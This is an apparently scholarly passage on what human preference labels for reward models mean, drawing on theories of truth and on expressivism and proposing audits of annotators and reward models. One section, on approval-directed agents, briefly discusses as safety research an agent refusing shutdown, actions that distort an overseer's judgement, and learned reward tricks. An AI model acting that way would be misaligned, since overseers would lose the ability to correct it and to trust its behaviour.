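So the same clips received different labels. Nobody in the study judged text, but a similar effect could occur there. An annotator who thinks a language model is usually wrong about astronomy may prefer a hedged answer to a flat "no", even if she knows that "no" is correct, because she doesn't want to encourage flat statements. She would do so consistently until her opinion of the model changed. An auditor should therefore find out what annotators had seen of the model or been told about it.

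### Auditing a dataset

An auditor can run three checks on a sample of pairs, hiding the annotators' earlier answers.

| Check | What to do | What a reversed choice suggests | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Show the identical pair again, preferably in another session | No judgement, or a weak one | She learned something, or changed her opinion of the model |
| Reword | Change the wording but keep the claims, tone and length | A preference constructed from surface features | The new wording changed something she cares about |
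| Swap | Show the same two responses in the opposite order | A choice based on position, often to save effort | Ordinary wavering between close responses |

The repeats should be analysed first because they supply the baseline for the other checks. If annotators reverse their choices on 20% of identical pairs and 22% of swapped pairs, order has little influence. If they reverse their choices on 45% of the swapped pairs, many of those choices depend on position.

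Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. At 50 cents a label, repeating 5% of a 10,000-label dataset costs $250. They consider 15 to 20 repeats enough to assess one annotator, which seems optimistic. An annotator who repeats 70% of her choices in the long run could easily score anywhere between 50% and 90% on 20 pairs, so a low score on so few is a reason to collect more repeats before dismissing her.

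Researchers who reword a question should have several people confirm that the versions are equivalent before any annotator sees them. For example, asking whether a response is "accurate" and then whether it is "accurate and complete" adds a criterion, so an annotator could answer differently without being inconsistent.

Swapping the order of the responses is worthwhile even where the overall imbalance looks small. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports a 5.1% difference in how often annotators preferred each position, with the second response ahead. Annotators may have favoured what they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Showing the same pairs in both orders would distinguish between these explanations.

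Researchers should also sort the reversals by annotator and by pair. If one annotator reverses her choices on most pairs, they should check her work and whether she understood the task. If most annotators reverse their choices on the same pair, the responses may be too similar or the question unclear, and replacing the annotators won't help.

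## Reading the label as endorsement of what the response says

If an annotator picks A, the answer that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, and picks it again a week later with the order of the two responses swapped, she has a stable judgement of some kind. On the endorsement reading, she accepts what A states, so her choice amounts to saying that the wall is visible from the Moon.

A developer might instead take her choice to mean that A is true. That seems to be a different claim, because it is about a response rather than a wall. Deflationists think the difference is slight, because they hold that calling a statement true adds nothing substantive to asserting it. Their arguments help explain why people so easily confuse endorsement with truth, and where the two differ.

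### The equivalence schema

Traditional theories of truth try to find what all true statements have in common, such as correspondence to the facts or coherence with a set of beliefs. Deflationists think there is no such thing to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997) describes the equivalence on which they build:

p is true if and only if p

For example, "The Great Wall is visible from the Moon" is true if and only if the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. Defenders of the traditional theories accept this too, but only deflationists hold that such sentences tell us everything significant about truth. In *Truth*, Horwich (1998) tries to show that they fully capture the concept of truth, and that the concept is therefore quite mundane.

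The encyclopedia illustrates the point with two truths. Caracas is the capital of Venezuela because of that country's political history, and the Earth revolves around the Sun because of the physics of the solar system. These explanations are unrelated, and nothing further explains why both statements are true. If that is right, an annotator could not bring an expertise in truth as such to both subjects. Research skills would help her with each, but only by helping her learn about Venezuela or the solar system.

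Frank Ramsey stated the idea briefly in his half of Ramsey and Moore's *Facts and Propositions* (1927). He argued that putting "it is true that" in front of "Caesar was murdered" adds nothing to what the sentence states. People add the extra words for emphasis or style, or to show where the statement fits in an argument. He concluded that there is "no separate problem of truth but merely a linguistic muddle", and that the real problem is what it is to judge or assert something. With labels, it is similarly useful to ask what an annotator does when she accepts a claim, rather than whether her label is "about truth".

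Ramsey considered a very simple account of belief, on which a chicken believes a kind of caterpillar to be poisonous if it avoids eating them, and avoiding them is useful to it if and only if they are poisonous. By this standard, an annotator's click would not usually count as a belief about the wall, since she earns the same fee for choosing A whether or not the wall is visible. But Ramsey set such beliefs aside in favour of those that people express in words and consciously assert or deny. Endorsement belongs with these, so we should compare the click with what people say when they agree with someone.

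### From "ditto" to "that is true"

In 1949, P. F. Strawson compared calling a statement true to making a promise. *Performative Theory of Truth* (Ezorsky, 1967) explains that he agreed with Ramsey that "true" adds nothing to what a speaker asserts, but thought that people use the word to *do* something. A person who says "I promise" is making a promise, not describing one, and a person who says "that's true" is likewise agreeing with a statement, not describing it. Strawson also compared the phrase to "ditto". If one person says that it is raining and another replies "ditto", the second person is responding to the first person's statement, but she is talking about the weather and has also said that it is raining.

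Strawson supported this with an argument about translation. Someone translating "'It's raining' is a grammatical English sentence" into French would leave the quoted words in English, because the sentence is about them, but would translate all of "It's true that it's raining." This suggests that a person who says it's true that it's raining is not describing an English sentence.

If a favourable mark on a response works like "ditto", an annotator who marks A favourably has said that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, and has not separately commented on A's quality. This reading does not apply when a response makes no claim. Strawson thought that a person who says "What I am now saying is false" is like someone who says "ditto" when nobody has spoken. An annotator who prefers one poem to another is in a similar position, because the poems may not make a claim for her to accept. Many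 of the prompts behind InstructGPT's comparisons asked for stories and other free writing, so it would be a mistake to read every label in the dataset as an endorsement.

However, repeating a statement is not quite the same as agreeing with it. If John says that snow is white and Mary then says "Snow is white", she may not have heard him. Grover, Camp and Belnap make this objection to Ramsey's account in *A Prosentential Theory of Truth* (1975). If Mary instead says "That is true", she acknowledges that John spoke first and so, as they put it, avoids a charge of plagiarism.

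Grover and colleagues treat "that is true" as a *prosentence*, which stands in for a sentence as a pronoun stands in for a noun. In "Mary wanted to buy a car, but she could only afford a motorbike", "she" takes its reference from "Mary". Similarly, "that is true" takes its whole content from an earlier sentence. They imagine adding a word to English, "thatt", which Mary could say in reply to John to mean whatever he had just said. A favourable click is similar to "thatt". It has no content by itself, and on the endorsement reading it takes its content from the response, whether or not the model that produced the response was asserting anything.

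Stating what an annotator accepts may require changing the response's wording. If John says "I am greedy" and Mary says "That's true", she agrees that John is greedy, not that she herself is. Likewise, an annotator who endorses the sentence "I cannot browse the web" accepts that the model cannot browse the web.

The theory also covers cases where the speaker doesn't agree. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prosentential Theory of Truth* gives the example "If what he said is true, we'll be out of this building before winter". The speaker may doubt what he said, but "what he said is true" still inherits its content from his statement. Such sentences are a problem for Strawson's theory, as Peter Geach objected, because the speaker isn't agreeing with anything.

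A preference label is less direct evidence of endorsement than a favourable mark, because it ranks one response above another. Inferring that an annotator who chose A accepts what A states is safest when the two responses contradict each other, as they do about whether the wall is visible. If both correctly say it isn't, and one adds Alan Bean's report, an annotator who accepts everything in both still has to choose one.

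### Endorsement as a commitment

The prosentential theory identifies the statement an annotator would be accepting, but it leaves open what accepting a statement involves. Robert Brandom answers this by treating assertion as a commitment. In *Pragmatism, Phenomenalism, and Truth Talk* (1988), he starts from the pragmatists William James and John Dewey and develops his own prosentential theory through objections to them. He combines that theory with his account of assertion in *Making It Explicit* (1994). A person who asserts something takes responsibility for justifying it if someone has good reason to challenge her, and she allows others to repeat it on her authority. She need not justify it until someone raises a doubt, and most assertions go unchallenged.

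An annotator who endorses A would be taking on this responsibility. If someone asks how she knows, she should be able to point to something, such as a book she read at school. She would also be committed to what follows from A. If the wall is visible from the Moon, then other structures that are as wide and stand out as well from their surroundings should be too, and she must accept this or give up the claim.

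An annotator who merely liked A has no such commitments. If asked why she chose it, she can say that it was friendly and clear, which fully answers the question. Annotators' reasons are therefore useful evidence for a developer. A reason for believing that the wall is visible suggests endorsement, while a reason for liking the prose suggests approval. The evidence is not conclusive, because annotators may give both kinds of reason or think of a respectable one afterwards.

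Brandom also changed the grammar of the prosentential theory. Grover and colleagues treated "that is true" as an indivisible unit, so they had to find hidden structure in sentences such as "Goldbach's conjecture is true". Brandom lets "is true" attach to any expression that picks out a statement. This is simpler, but as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the expression may then add content of its own. A speaker who says that what "that conniving, good-for-nothing bum" said was true both agrees with him and insults him. Similarly, an annotator who writes "The friendlier answer is true" both accepts the answer and records something she may like about it. A developer who saw only her click could not separate the two.

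Some critics think any such account is circular. To assert something, they say, is to present it as true, so we can't explain "true" by what people do when they assert things. Armour-Garb and Woodbridge (2023), in *Answering the conceptual challenge*, defend deflationism against this objection. One of their replies is that assertion is a basic notion that needs no analysis, and that we can still describe what sets it apart without using the word "true". When we assert that snow is white, we present the world as one in which snow is white. Another reply is that assertion does have an analysis, but in terms that don't mention truth. Brandom's commitments are the kind of terms this analysis would need.

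The first reply also covers responses about things that do not exist. Armour-Garb and Woodbridge consider someone who asserts that Vulcan is a planet. She cannot be describing Vulcan, because there is no such planet, but she can still present the world as containing one. Similarly, an annotator who endorses a response about a book that the model invented has accepted something definite and mistaken about the world, even though the book does not exist.

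### Three tests

We can test whether approval, endorsement and truth are different by trying to affirm one while denying another.

An annotator can coherently call B "true, but a bad answer". By the equivalence schema, she is saying that the wall is not visible from the Moon and that B is a bad answer. She may find B curt, or think that it should have explained where the myth came from. "A good answer, but false" also makes sense. A teacher who asks for a tempting wrong option for a quiz needs a false answer, and someone can admire the way A is written while rejecting what it states. So an annotator can endorse what a response says without approving of the response, or the reverse.

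Some annotators may well use "good" so that no false answer to a factual question counts as good, because the user wanted the facts. They would contradict themselves if they called such an answer good but false, but they could still call a true answer bad because it was unclear or irrelevant. A developer who knew that they used the word this way could infer from "this is a good answer" that they accepted the answer as true, but couldn't infer that they thought an answer good just because they accepted it.

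By contrast, an annotator who said "I accept it, but it is false" would commit herself both to the claim that the wall is visible from the Moon, by accepting A, and to the claim that it is not, by calling A false. Nobody could rely on her for either claim. Yet what she describes is possible, since people often accept things that are false. Philosophers call the puzzle about such sentences Moore's paradox, after G. E. Moore, the other speaker in Ramsey's symposium.

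The trouble arises only when she says it about a particular claim she accepts at the time. "I accepted it, but it was false" is an ordinary admission of a mistake. "Some of what I have accepted today is probably false" is sensible modesty, because she doesn't know which claims those are. She can also say "I lean towards A, but it may be false", because leaning towards a claim is not yet accepting it.

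A developer who has read Alan Bean's report should say of an annotator who believes the myth, "She accepts it, but it is false." In Brandom's terms, he attributes one commitment to her and undertakes the opposite one himself. If he called her claim true, he would be attributing a commitment to her and sharing it. He can therefore see the difference between what she endorses and what is true. She may see it later, but she can't apply it to a claim while she accepts that claim.

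"All 100 annotators accept it, but it is false" is also coherent, and would be however many people accepted the claim. This would not hold on every theory of truth. On a view associated with C. S. Peirce, a statement is true if and only if an unlimited community would believe it in the long run. The Internet Encyclopedia points out that the equivalence schema includes no such condition. For p to be true, nobody has to believe p or even be able to find out whether p. Deflationism gives a developer no reason to treat a unanimous label as correct, even though its supporters say that "that's true" expresses agreement.

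### Telling annotators to mark what is true

A developer who is unhappy with the 70 labels for A might change the instruction from "Choose the response you accept" to "Choose the response that is true". A sincere annotator who has already made up her mind about the wall will choose the same response under either instruction, because she takes whatever she accepts to be true. She can't set aside her false beliefs because she doesn't know which ones are false.

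The new wording can still affect annotators who have not made up their minds, or who were judging something else. Take the mixed group from earlier, in which 40 believers, 20 people who enjoyed the prose and 10 unlucky fact-checkers chose A. Suppose the new instruction leads the 20 to ignore the prose, and 12 of them realise they doubt the wall is visible and switch to B. The split is now 58 to 42, and A's lead in the fitted scores drops from 0.85 to ln(58/42) ≈ 0.32.

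Suppose also that 15 of the believers take the word "true" as a cue to check, find Bean's report and switch as well. Now 43 annotators choose A and 57 choose B, which puts B ahead by ln(57/43) ≈ 0.28. These numbers are invented, but an instruction about truth could reverse the order of the two scores in this way, by changing the annotators' criteria and their effort.

The remaining 43 are already following the instruction as well as they can. They choose A because they think it is true, so a firmer instruction gives them no reason to choose B. The 15 who switched did so because of what they read, and they would probably have switched under the old instruction if they had read the same report. To correct the remaining errors, the developer has to give the annotators evidence or time to look for it, or ask people who know more about the subject.

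### "Yes" and "true"

The choice of words may also affect how sure an annotator needs to be. Ezorsky objects that Strawson treated "that's true" as interchangeable with "yes". A person who is asked whether she agrees with Smith can naturally say "Yes, but my opinion isn't worth very much", and add that she hasn't studied the evidence. But it sounds strange to say that Smith's statement is true and then add the same disclaimer. Ezorsky concludes that calling a statement "true" conveys that there is adequate evidence for it, while "yes" may express only agreement.

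This is a good observation, but it doesn't show that "true" adds to the content of a statement. It sounds equally strange to say "The wall is visible from the Moon, but my opinion isn't worth very much; I haven't studied the evidence", which doesn't use the word "true". Flat assertion itself seems to require evidence, as we would expect if people take responsibility for justifying what they assert. A deflationist can therefore accept Ezorsky's contrast and explain it by the weakness of "yes".

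For labels, the contrast suggests that an annotator could answer "Do you agree with this response?" and "Is this response true?" differently without changing her beliefs. A vague memory that the wall is visible from the Moon may be enough for her to agree with the claim but not to call it true. If the form allows it, she might answer "yes" to the first question and "not sure" to the second. If she has to choose between A and B, she will probably choose A for both questions, in which case the stricter wording makes no difference to the data.

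It also suggests that many labels may fall short of endorsement even when they express agreement. Someone who endorses a claim is answerable for it, whereas someone who says "yes, but don't rely on me" is trying to avoid that. Ezorsky's evidence is how certain sentences sound to English speakers, so it would take an experiment to find out whether annotators really apply a higher standard when they see the word "true". The experiment would show each wording to a different randomly chosen group.

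### Blind endorsement

So far the annotator has known what she was accepting, but people often call statements true without knowing what the statements are. Ezorsky's example is "Everything the pope says is true", said by someone who hasn't heard everything he has said. Such *blind* uses are a problem for the claim that "true" is redundant. We can replace "It is true that Caesar was murdered" with "Caesar was murdered", but the speaker can't replace her remark about the pope with a list of his statements, because she doesn't know them all.

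Ramsey had seen the problem in the sentence "He is always right", which he proposed to analyse as "For all p, if he asserts p, then p". This analysis removes the word "true", but ordinary English cannot express it, because "then p" lacks a verb until we replace p with a sentence. Ramsey thought this was only a quirk of grammar.

Strawson could say that the speaker endorses all the pope's statements at once, without knowing them. That is plausible for the pope, but Ezorsky points out that it fails for "I hope that what Jones says will be true", because the speaker is only hoping, not endorsing what Jones will say. Strawson later conceded that calling a statement true is at least partly making a statement about a statement. He offered "Things are as the pope says they are" as a paraphrase that avoids the word "true".

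Ezorsky was not satisfied with this reply, since a defender of the correspondence theory can also avoid the word "true" by saying that everything the pope says corresponds to the facts. Ramsey had claimed that the word was superfluous, and a paraphrase that needs other words in its place doesn't establish that. Strawson seems to have kept the formula but dropped the theory it was meant to support. According to 3:16 AM's *Strawson on Truth and Belief*, he abandoned the performative theory in the mid-1950s and came to present himself as having simply adopted Ramsey's account. Rumfitt (2019), in *Truth*, attributes to him the view that a statement is true if and only if things are as the speaker states them to be.

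Later deflationists used this difficulty to explain why we have the word "true". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who trusts Smith completely. He can't express this by repeating her statements one by one, but he can say "Everything Smith says is true". On this view, "true" is useful because it lets us generalise over statements that we can't list. Strawson's early theory had emphasised endorsement, though it also allowed for uses of "true" that express doubt or surprise. The endorsement reading of labels requires only that annotators can accept a statement by marking it, so it doesn't depend on Strawson's theory. Blind uses show that annotators might accept a statement this way without knowing what it is.

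An annotator can easily prefer a long response without checking all of it. She may read the first two paragraphs, find them correct and skip the rest. Or she may trust a technical passage she doesn't understand because the parts she does understand are right. If her label endorses the whole response, it expresses the claim "Everything this response states is true".

How much the annotator has then accepted depends on what the response says. The Internet Encyclopedia explains this with an idea of Belnap's. If John has said only that gas prices, taxes and baseball players' salaries are too high, someone who says "Everything John said is true" has asserted those three things, even if she doesn't know he mentioned baseball. Similarly, an annotator who endorses a whole response has committed herself to a false date in the paragraph she skipped, though she might well refuse to accept that date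 if asked about it by itself.

Even an annotator who reads everything should hesitate to endorse a long response as a whole. If each of ten statements independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. An annotator may prefer a good response that she thinks probably contains one mistake, but she is not endorsing everything it states.

A blind label can be reliable if the annotator has good reason to trust the source. But it is evidence of her trust, and only very weak evidence of what she would think of a particular statement in the part she didn't read. A developer can look for blind labels by reversing one statement deep in a response, keeping the tone and length the same, and showing the altered pair to similar annotators. If they prefer the altered response as often as others preferred the original, they either did not notice the statement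 or did not mind whether it was true.

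## Reading the label as approval of the response

Some annotators still prefer a response after learning that one of its statements is false, so they evidently weren't endorsing everything it states. On the approval reading, their labels express approval of the response, much as applause expresses approval of a performance.

A similar view in moral philosophy, called expressivism, holds that a person who calls stealing wrong is expressing an attitude to stealing, not describing it. Philosophers have argued over this view for about ninety years, and both its attractions and its main difficulty also apply to preference labels.

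### Expressing an attitude and reporting one

In the 1930s A. J. Ayer argued that someone who says "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that you stole the money. He thought the word "wrongly" expresses her disapproval, as a tone of horror would. Soon afterwards, Charles Stevenson stressed that people also use moral words to change each other's attitudes. He added that two people who agree on every fact can still disagree, because one favours what the other opposes.

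Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard later turned these ideas into a theory of meaning. Schroeder (2008), in *What is the Frege-Geach Problem?*, explains that their method is to give the meaning of a sentence by saying what state of mind a person is in when she thinks it. A person who thinks that grass is green has a belief about grass. On Blackburn's account, a person who thinks that stealing is wrong disapproves of stealing. On Gibbard's account, she accepts norms that forbid it or, in his later work, has a plan about what to do.

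Expressing an attitude is different from reporting one. A person who says "I disapprove of stealing" describes herself, and says something false if she doesn't disapprove, while a person who says "Stealing is wrong" expresses the attitude without mentioning herself. Two annotators who say "I like A more" and "I like B more" can both be right and have nothing to argue about, but they disagree if they say "A is better" and "B is better". An expressivist will say that their attitudes clash, like those of two people who share a car and want to drive to different towns.

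Preference data involve both expressing a preference and reporting one. The annotator expresses her preference by clicking, and the developer reports it by recording that she preferred A. The developer can keep that record while thinking A is a dreadful answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embedding Problem Response Strategies* makes the same distinction about ordinary speech. Someone who says that Sarah thinks cursing is wrong attributes the attitude to Sarah and need not share it.

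### Two goldfish and a wall

In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert compares two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from GPT-4o. In one, the goldfish calls the world vast and an ocean grows in her heart. In the other, the goldfish looks forward to fresh flakes and perhaps a castle. Lambert asks which poem is better and contrasts this question with "Who is president of the United States?", which has a right answer.

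Approval explains a preference between the poems very well. An annotator who picks the one about the ocean isn't claiming that any such goldfish exists, and no fact about goldfish would show that she chose wrongly. Approval also explains a preference between two correct answers about the Great Wall, one warm and one curt. But accuracy can still affect the choice between the poems. The poem with the castle mentions a goldfish's three-second memory, a popular but false belief like the one about the wall, and an annotator who knew this might mark the poem down.

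Woods (2017) points out in *The Frege-Geach Problem* that a person can approve of two inconsistent things without her attitudes clashing, whereas two inconsistent beliefs do clash. An annotator could give both answers about the wall full marks for style, but she couldn't knowingly believe both.

The original Great Wall pair fits the account less well, because the labeler's approval depends on a factual belief. Someone who chose A because she thought the wall was visible from the Moon would normally stop preferring it on learning otherwise, whereas nobody stops preferring a poem on learning that there was no goldfish. An expressivist can accept this, since she can hold that "better" expresses approval while "visible from the Moon" describes a fact.

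### Liking, approval and approval on reflection

"Approval" covers several attitudes, which can favor different responses. An annotator may like A at first sight because it is friendly, but find it too chatty and prefer B when she applies her own standards for a good answer. Or, if she believes the myth, she may judge that A meets her standards, including accuracy, then change her mind after reading Alan Bean's report and thinking it over.

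People also have attitudes toward what they like, and Lambert mentions economists who think this makes preferences very hard to measure. An annotator may enjoy flattery but wish she didn't. If she chooses the flattering response, her label accurately reflects what she likes but misrepresents her standards. Lambert also notes that preferences can drift while a person labels many examples in a row, so her standards may shift too.

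A quick click probably records which response the annotator likes, with some influence from her standards. Approval on reflection is mostly hypothetical, because few annotators get the time or the evidence to reach it. A developer could approximate it by asking the same annotator to choose three times: after one reading, after she has written down what makes a good answer to the prompt, and after she has seen the relevant evidence. If she switches the second time, she had liked something that her standards don't support. If she switches only the third time, her standards were probably stable and her information was poor.

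### Approval as a target

Some researchers have proposed that an AI system should aim for approval, even where there is a fact to get right. Paul Christiano's Arbital essay *Abstract approval-direction* describes an agent that picks the action its human operator would rate most highly "upon reflection". He contrasts it with a goal-directed agent, which maximizes a function its designers wrote to measure how good each outcome is.

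Christiano's main argument is that an operator needs to know less to judge an action than to judge a whole possible future. Judging a future might require people to learn more than humanity yet knows and settle what kind of society they want, while judging an action well enough to guide the agent requires knowing only what the agent knows. He imagines an agent choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Say the evidence makes it 60% likely that the diamond is in the left box, though it is really in the right one. An operator who studied the same evidence for at least as long as the agent would approve of choosing the left box. Since the agent can't see inside the boxes, it will choose the left one whether it seeks her approval or the diamond, so aiming at approval makes it no less accurate in such a case.

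An agent that does what it predicts its user would approve of may also be safer than one that pursues a goal. If it considered taking a user's brain apart to find out what she wants, it would only need to predict that she would object to rule the plan out. If she told it to shut down and it calculated that it could serve her better by staying on, it would still shut down unless it expected her to approve of its refusal. A goal-directed agent with a slightly wrong goal would lack this protection.

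The diamond argument depends on the approver having considered at least as much evidence as the model, and ordinary preference labels don't meet this condition. A language model's training data may include NASA's page as well as a thousand repetitions of the myth, while the annotator has a few minutes and her memory. A policy that learns to predict her approval of A can therefore move away from the truth. Christiano worries about this too. He writes that reflection would in practice have to be fairly short, perhaps a week of work with the help of existing AI systems, and he leaves open whether that would inform people well enough. He also warns that an agent might find actions whose description alone distorts the reader's judgement.

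In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner of Google DeepMind discusses a more recent form of this idea, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA). MONA trains an agent on a person's judgment of whether each of its actions is generally good, to prevent it from learning multi-step tricks for collecting reward.

### The embedding problem

Someone who says "A is better" may be approving of A, but someone who says "If A is better, the developer should train on it" is not. Yet "A is better" seems to mean the same thing in both sentences. This is the embedding problem, which Peter Geach raised against a family of theories in papers published in 1960 and 1965.

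In *Assertion*, Geach (1965) credits the logician Gottlob Frege with the point he starts from, that a proposition has the same content whether a speaker asserts it or only puts it forward for consideration, as in an "if" clause. Geach argues against theories that explain a word by the act people perform with it. On one such theory, to call an act bad is to condemn it. On another, to call a statement true is to confirm or concede it. The second fits Strawson's account of "that's true" as a way of agreeing, although Geach does not name him there. Duarte d'Almeida (2016), in *Geach and Ascriptivism*, connects Geach's attack on such theories of truth with J. L. Austin.

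Geach's example, slightly reworded, is a father's piece of moral reasoning:

1. If it is bad to torment the cat, it is bad to get your little brother to torment it.
2. It is bad to torment the cat.
3. So it is bad to get your little brother to torment it.

This is *modus ponens*, the plainly valid inference from "if p then q" and p to q. The father condemns tormenting the cat in line 2, but he condemns nothing in line 1, and someone who saw no harm in tormenting cats could also say line 1. If the meaning of "bad" were the act of condemning, the word would mean different things in line 2 and in the "if" clause. The argument would then fail in the same way as Woods's example, in which Barclays is a bank, banks are the shores of bodies of water, and so Barclays is the shore of a body of water. Geach concludes that "bad" must keep one meaning throughout, and that this meaning can't be the act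 of condemning.

Schroeder stresses that the problem goes well beyond this form of argument. A speaker can say "Is this good?", "This is not good" or "Max hopes that this is good" without commending anything.

### Replies to Geach

R. M. Hare replied that everyone has a version of this problem. "This is green" and "This is not green" are true in different circumstances, but "green" means the same in both because "not" changes the whole sentence in a regular way. Expressivists then need equally regular rules for attitudes.

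Blackburn offered such a rule in 1984. On his account, line 1 expresses disapproval of a combination of attitudes, namely disapproving of tormenting the cat but not of getting your brother to do it. A father who accepts lines 1 and 2 but not line 3 has the combination of attitudes he disapproves of. Philosophers call this approach a *logic of attitudes* because it explains why arguments are valid by how attitudes fit together.

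Mark van Roojen objected in 1996 that the rule makes too many arguments valid. Suppose an annotator thinks that flattery is bad. She also thinks it is bad to disapprove of flattery without disapproving of jargon, because her supervisor insists on treating the two alike. On Blackburn's account, this second thought is the same attitude as "If flattery is bad, jargon is bad", so she should be able to conclude that jargon is bad. But that conclusion doesn't follow, because her supervisor's insistence gives her a reason to treat the two alike without showing that anything is wrong with jargon.

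Negation also causes trouble. An annotator who doesn't think that A is bad may have no view, or she may think that A is *not* bad. Expressivists can describe having no view as a lack of disapproval. To describe thinking that A is not bad, they have had to add another attitude, such as tolerance, and critics ask why tolerance should conflict with disapproval in the way that a belief conflicts with its denial. An empty box beside "bad response" on an annotation form is ambiguous in the same way.

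The logic of attitudes is part of a larger project that Blackburn calls *quasi-realism*, which begins with attitudes and tries to earn the right to talk as if moral judgements were true. James Dreier argued that deflationism about truth is not enough to do this. On the deflationist view, "It is true that flattery is bad" adds nothing to "Flattery is bad", so expressivists can call moral sentences true and then try to explain "if" and "not" in terms of truth, as others do. Dreier's counterexample uses an invented word. In Woods's version, people greet Bob by saying "Bob is hiyo". A deflationist can add that this sentence is true if and only if Bob is hiyo, but nobody will thereby understand "If Bob is hiyo, then he's in Princeton." An annotator's click has the same limitation, because annotators know how to use it but nobody has given it a meaning inside an "if".

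On *hybrid* views, an evaluative sentence expresses both a belief and an attitude. An annotator who calls A good might believe that A is accurate and also approve of accurate answers. The belief can then explain how "good" works in inferences, because "If A is accurate" raises no special difficulty. This suits the Great Wall pair much better than approval alone. However, another annotator who calls A good may believe that it is friendly and approve of friendliness, so the two use the same word for different beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar difficulty within one person's reasoning. If what the person approves of changes between a premise and the conclusion, the meaning of "good" changes too, and the argument is again open to Geach's charge of equivocation.

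Gibbard's reply gives a developer something to work with. He pairs each way the facts might be with each set of norms a person might accept, and treats a judgement as ruling out some of the pairs. With two possible facts and two possible norms, the Great Wall comparison looks like this:

| | Norm: prefer the accurate answer | Norm: prefer the warmer answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The wall is visible** | A is better | A is better |
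| **The wall is not visible** | B is better | A is better |

An annotator who judges B better must think the wall isn't visible and prefer accuracy, which rules out three of the four pairs. An annotator who judges A better rules out only one pair, since she may believe the myth, prefer warmth, or both. The developer can ask her, "If the wall is not visible, which answer is better?" If she says B, she rules out the bottom right pair too, which leaves only the top row and commits her to the wall being visible. If she says A again, she probably cares more about warmth, although strictly the same three pairs remain.

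Real annotators have many more than two norms, so the deduction is rarely this neat. Schroeder thinks Gibbard's method assumes that certain states of mind disagree but doesn't explain why, and the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the same pairs could represent the beliefs of someone who thinks moral norms describe facts. Neither objection affects using the table to interpret labels.

### Approving of p and of "if p then q"

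Woods considers the objections to these replies inconclusive, while Schroeder is more pessimistic. Duarte d'Almeida argues that Geach's original point poses no general obstacle to the theories Geach attacked, which concern standalone utterances. Whatever the outcome for moral language, an annotator's click is always a standalone act and never part of a conditional. The approval reading is a claim about what annotators do when they choose a response, so it can be right even if expressivism is wrong about the meaning of "better".

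But approval of responses doesn't carry the commitments that acceptance does. Consider three responses that an annotator might mark:

- p: "The Great Wall is visible from the Moon."
- If p then q: "If the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, a wide motorway is too."
- q: "A wide motorway is visible from the Moon."

Someone who asserts p and "if p then q" is committed to q, but an annotator who marks responses stating the first two favourably has no such commitment. She may find p charming and the conditional clever, and still think q a silly thing to tell a user. Her three marks are consistent because she approved of the conditional response without accepting what it states.

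Fitting a reward model doesn't supply the missing commitment. The model can assign any scores to the three responses, and if annotators consistently prefer both p and the conditional to q, training pushes q's score below the other two.

Scores do guarantee one kind of coherence, a consistent order. If response A scores above B and B scores above C, then A scores above C. Reward models therefore cannot capture a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows. Some human preferences form such cycles, and so do some judgements by language models. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that cycles in a model's judgements are more common when it ranks responses in pairs than when it scores each one separately and compares the distributions of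 its scores. But heights and prices also have a consistent order, and that order has nothing to do with whether one response contradicts another.

### Scoring p, not-p and p-and-q

A developer can test whether a reward model's scores behave like judgements of truth. The test uses short responses to a single prompt, such as "Is the Great Wall visible to the naked eye from the Moon?", because scores for different prompts are not comparable. The responses should match in tone and, as far as possible, in length.

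| Comparison | If the labels expressed only what annotators accept or what is true | What approval might produce |
|---|---|---|
| p and not-p, each against "I don't know" | The two predicted chances of being preferred add up to 1 at most | Both can be well above one half |
| p-and-q against p | The conjunction never scores higher, since it can't be more probable | The conjunction scores higher because it is more informative |
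| p with a true q against p with a false q | The version with the true q scores higher | The two score about the same |

The limit in the top row assumes that nobody prefers an answer they reject to an admission of ignorance. Suppose the reward model scores p and not-p each 0.85 above "I don't know". It then predicts that 70% of annotators would prefer p to "I don't know" and 70% would prefer not-p. If the prediction is right, at least 40 of every 100 annotators would prefer each of two contradictory answers to "I don't know". They may do so without being confused, simply because they dislike being left without an answer, which is a form of approval.

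A higher score for the conjunction isn't a fault by itself either, since a user who asks about the wall may reasonably want to hear more than "no". The last comparison matters because it holds length and warmth constant. It pairs "The wall isn't visible from the Moon, and it is in China" with the same sentence ending in "Japan", so a reward model that scores the two alike is insensitive to a plain error.

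One example proves little, so the developer should use several hundred claims, with p true in half of them. She should also phrase the negations in more than one way, for instance as "too narrow to see", because the scores might depend on the word "not" itself.

The closest recent studies test language models, not reward models fitted to human labels. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, cites an experiment in which Llama 2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one. Newer models still have trouble with negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) compared the answers of eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, to prompts with and without a negation, and found that the answer changed in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases, depending on the model. Developers usually build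 reward models from language models, so reward models may well inherit this weakness.

Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, come closer to testing conjunctions. They asked six language models to judge 500 exchanges between users and AI systems against 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's specification for its models, both separately and together. An exchange complies with a set of rules only if it complies with every rule in it, so a judge that finds a violation of one rule should also find that the exchange violates the set. Such conflicts occurred in roughly 10–30% of exchanges with two rules and in 40–80% with all 57. In one case, Claude Haiku 5.5 found that advice about melatonin for a ten-year-old broke the rule on regulated advice, but found no violation when it judged the same exchange against the full set.

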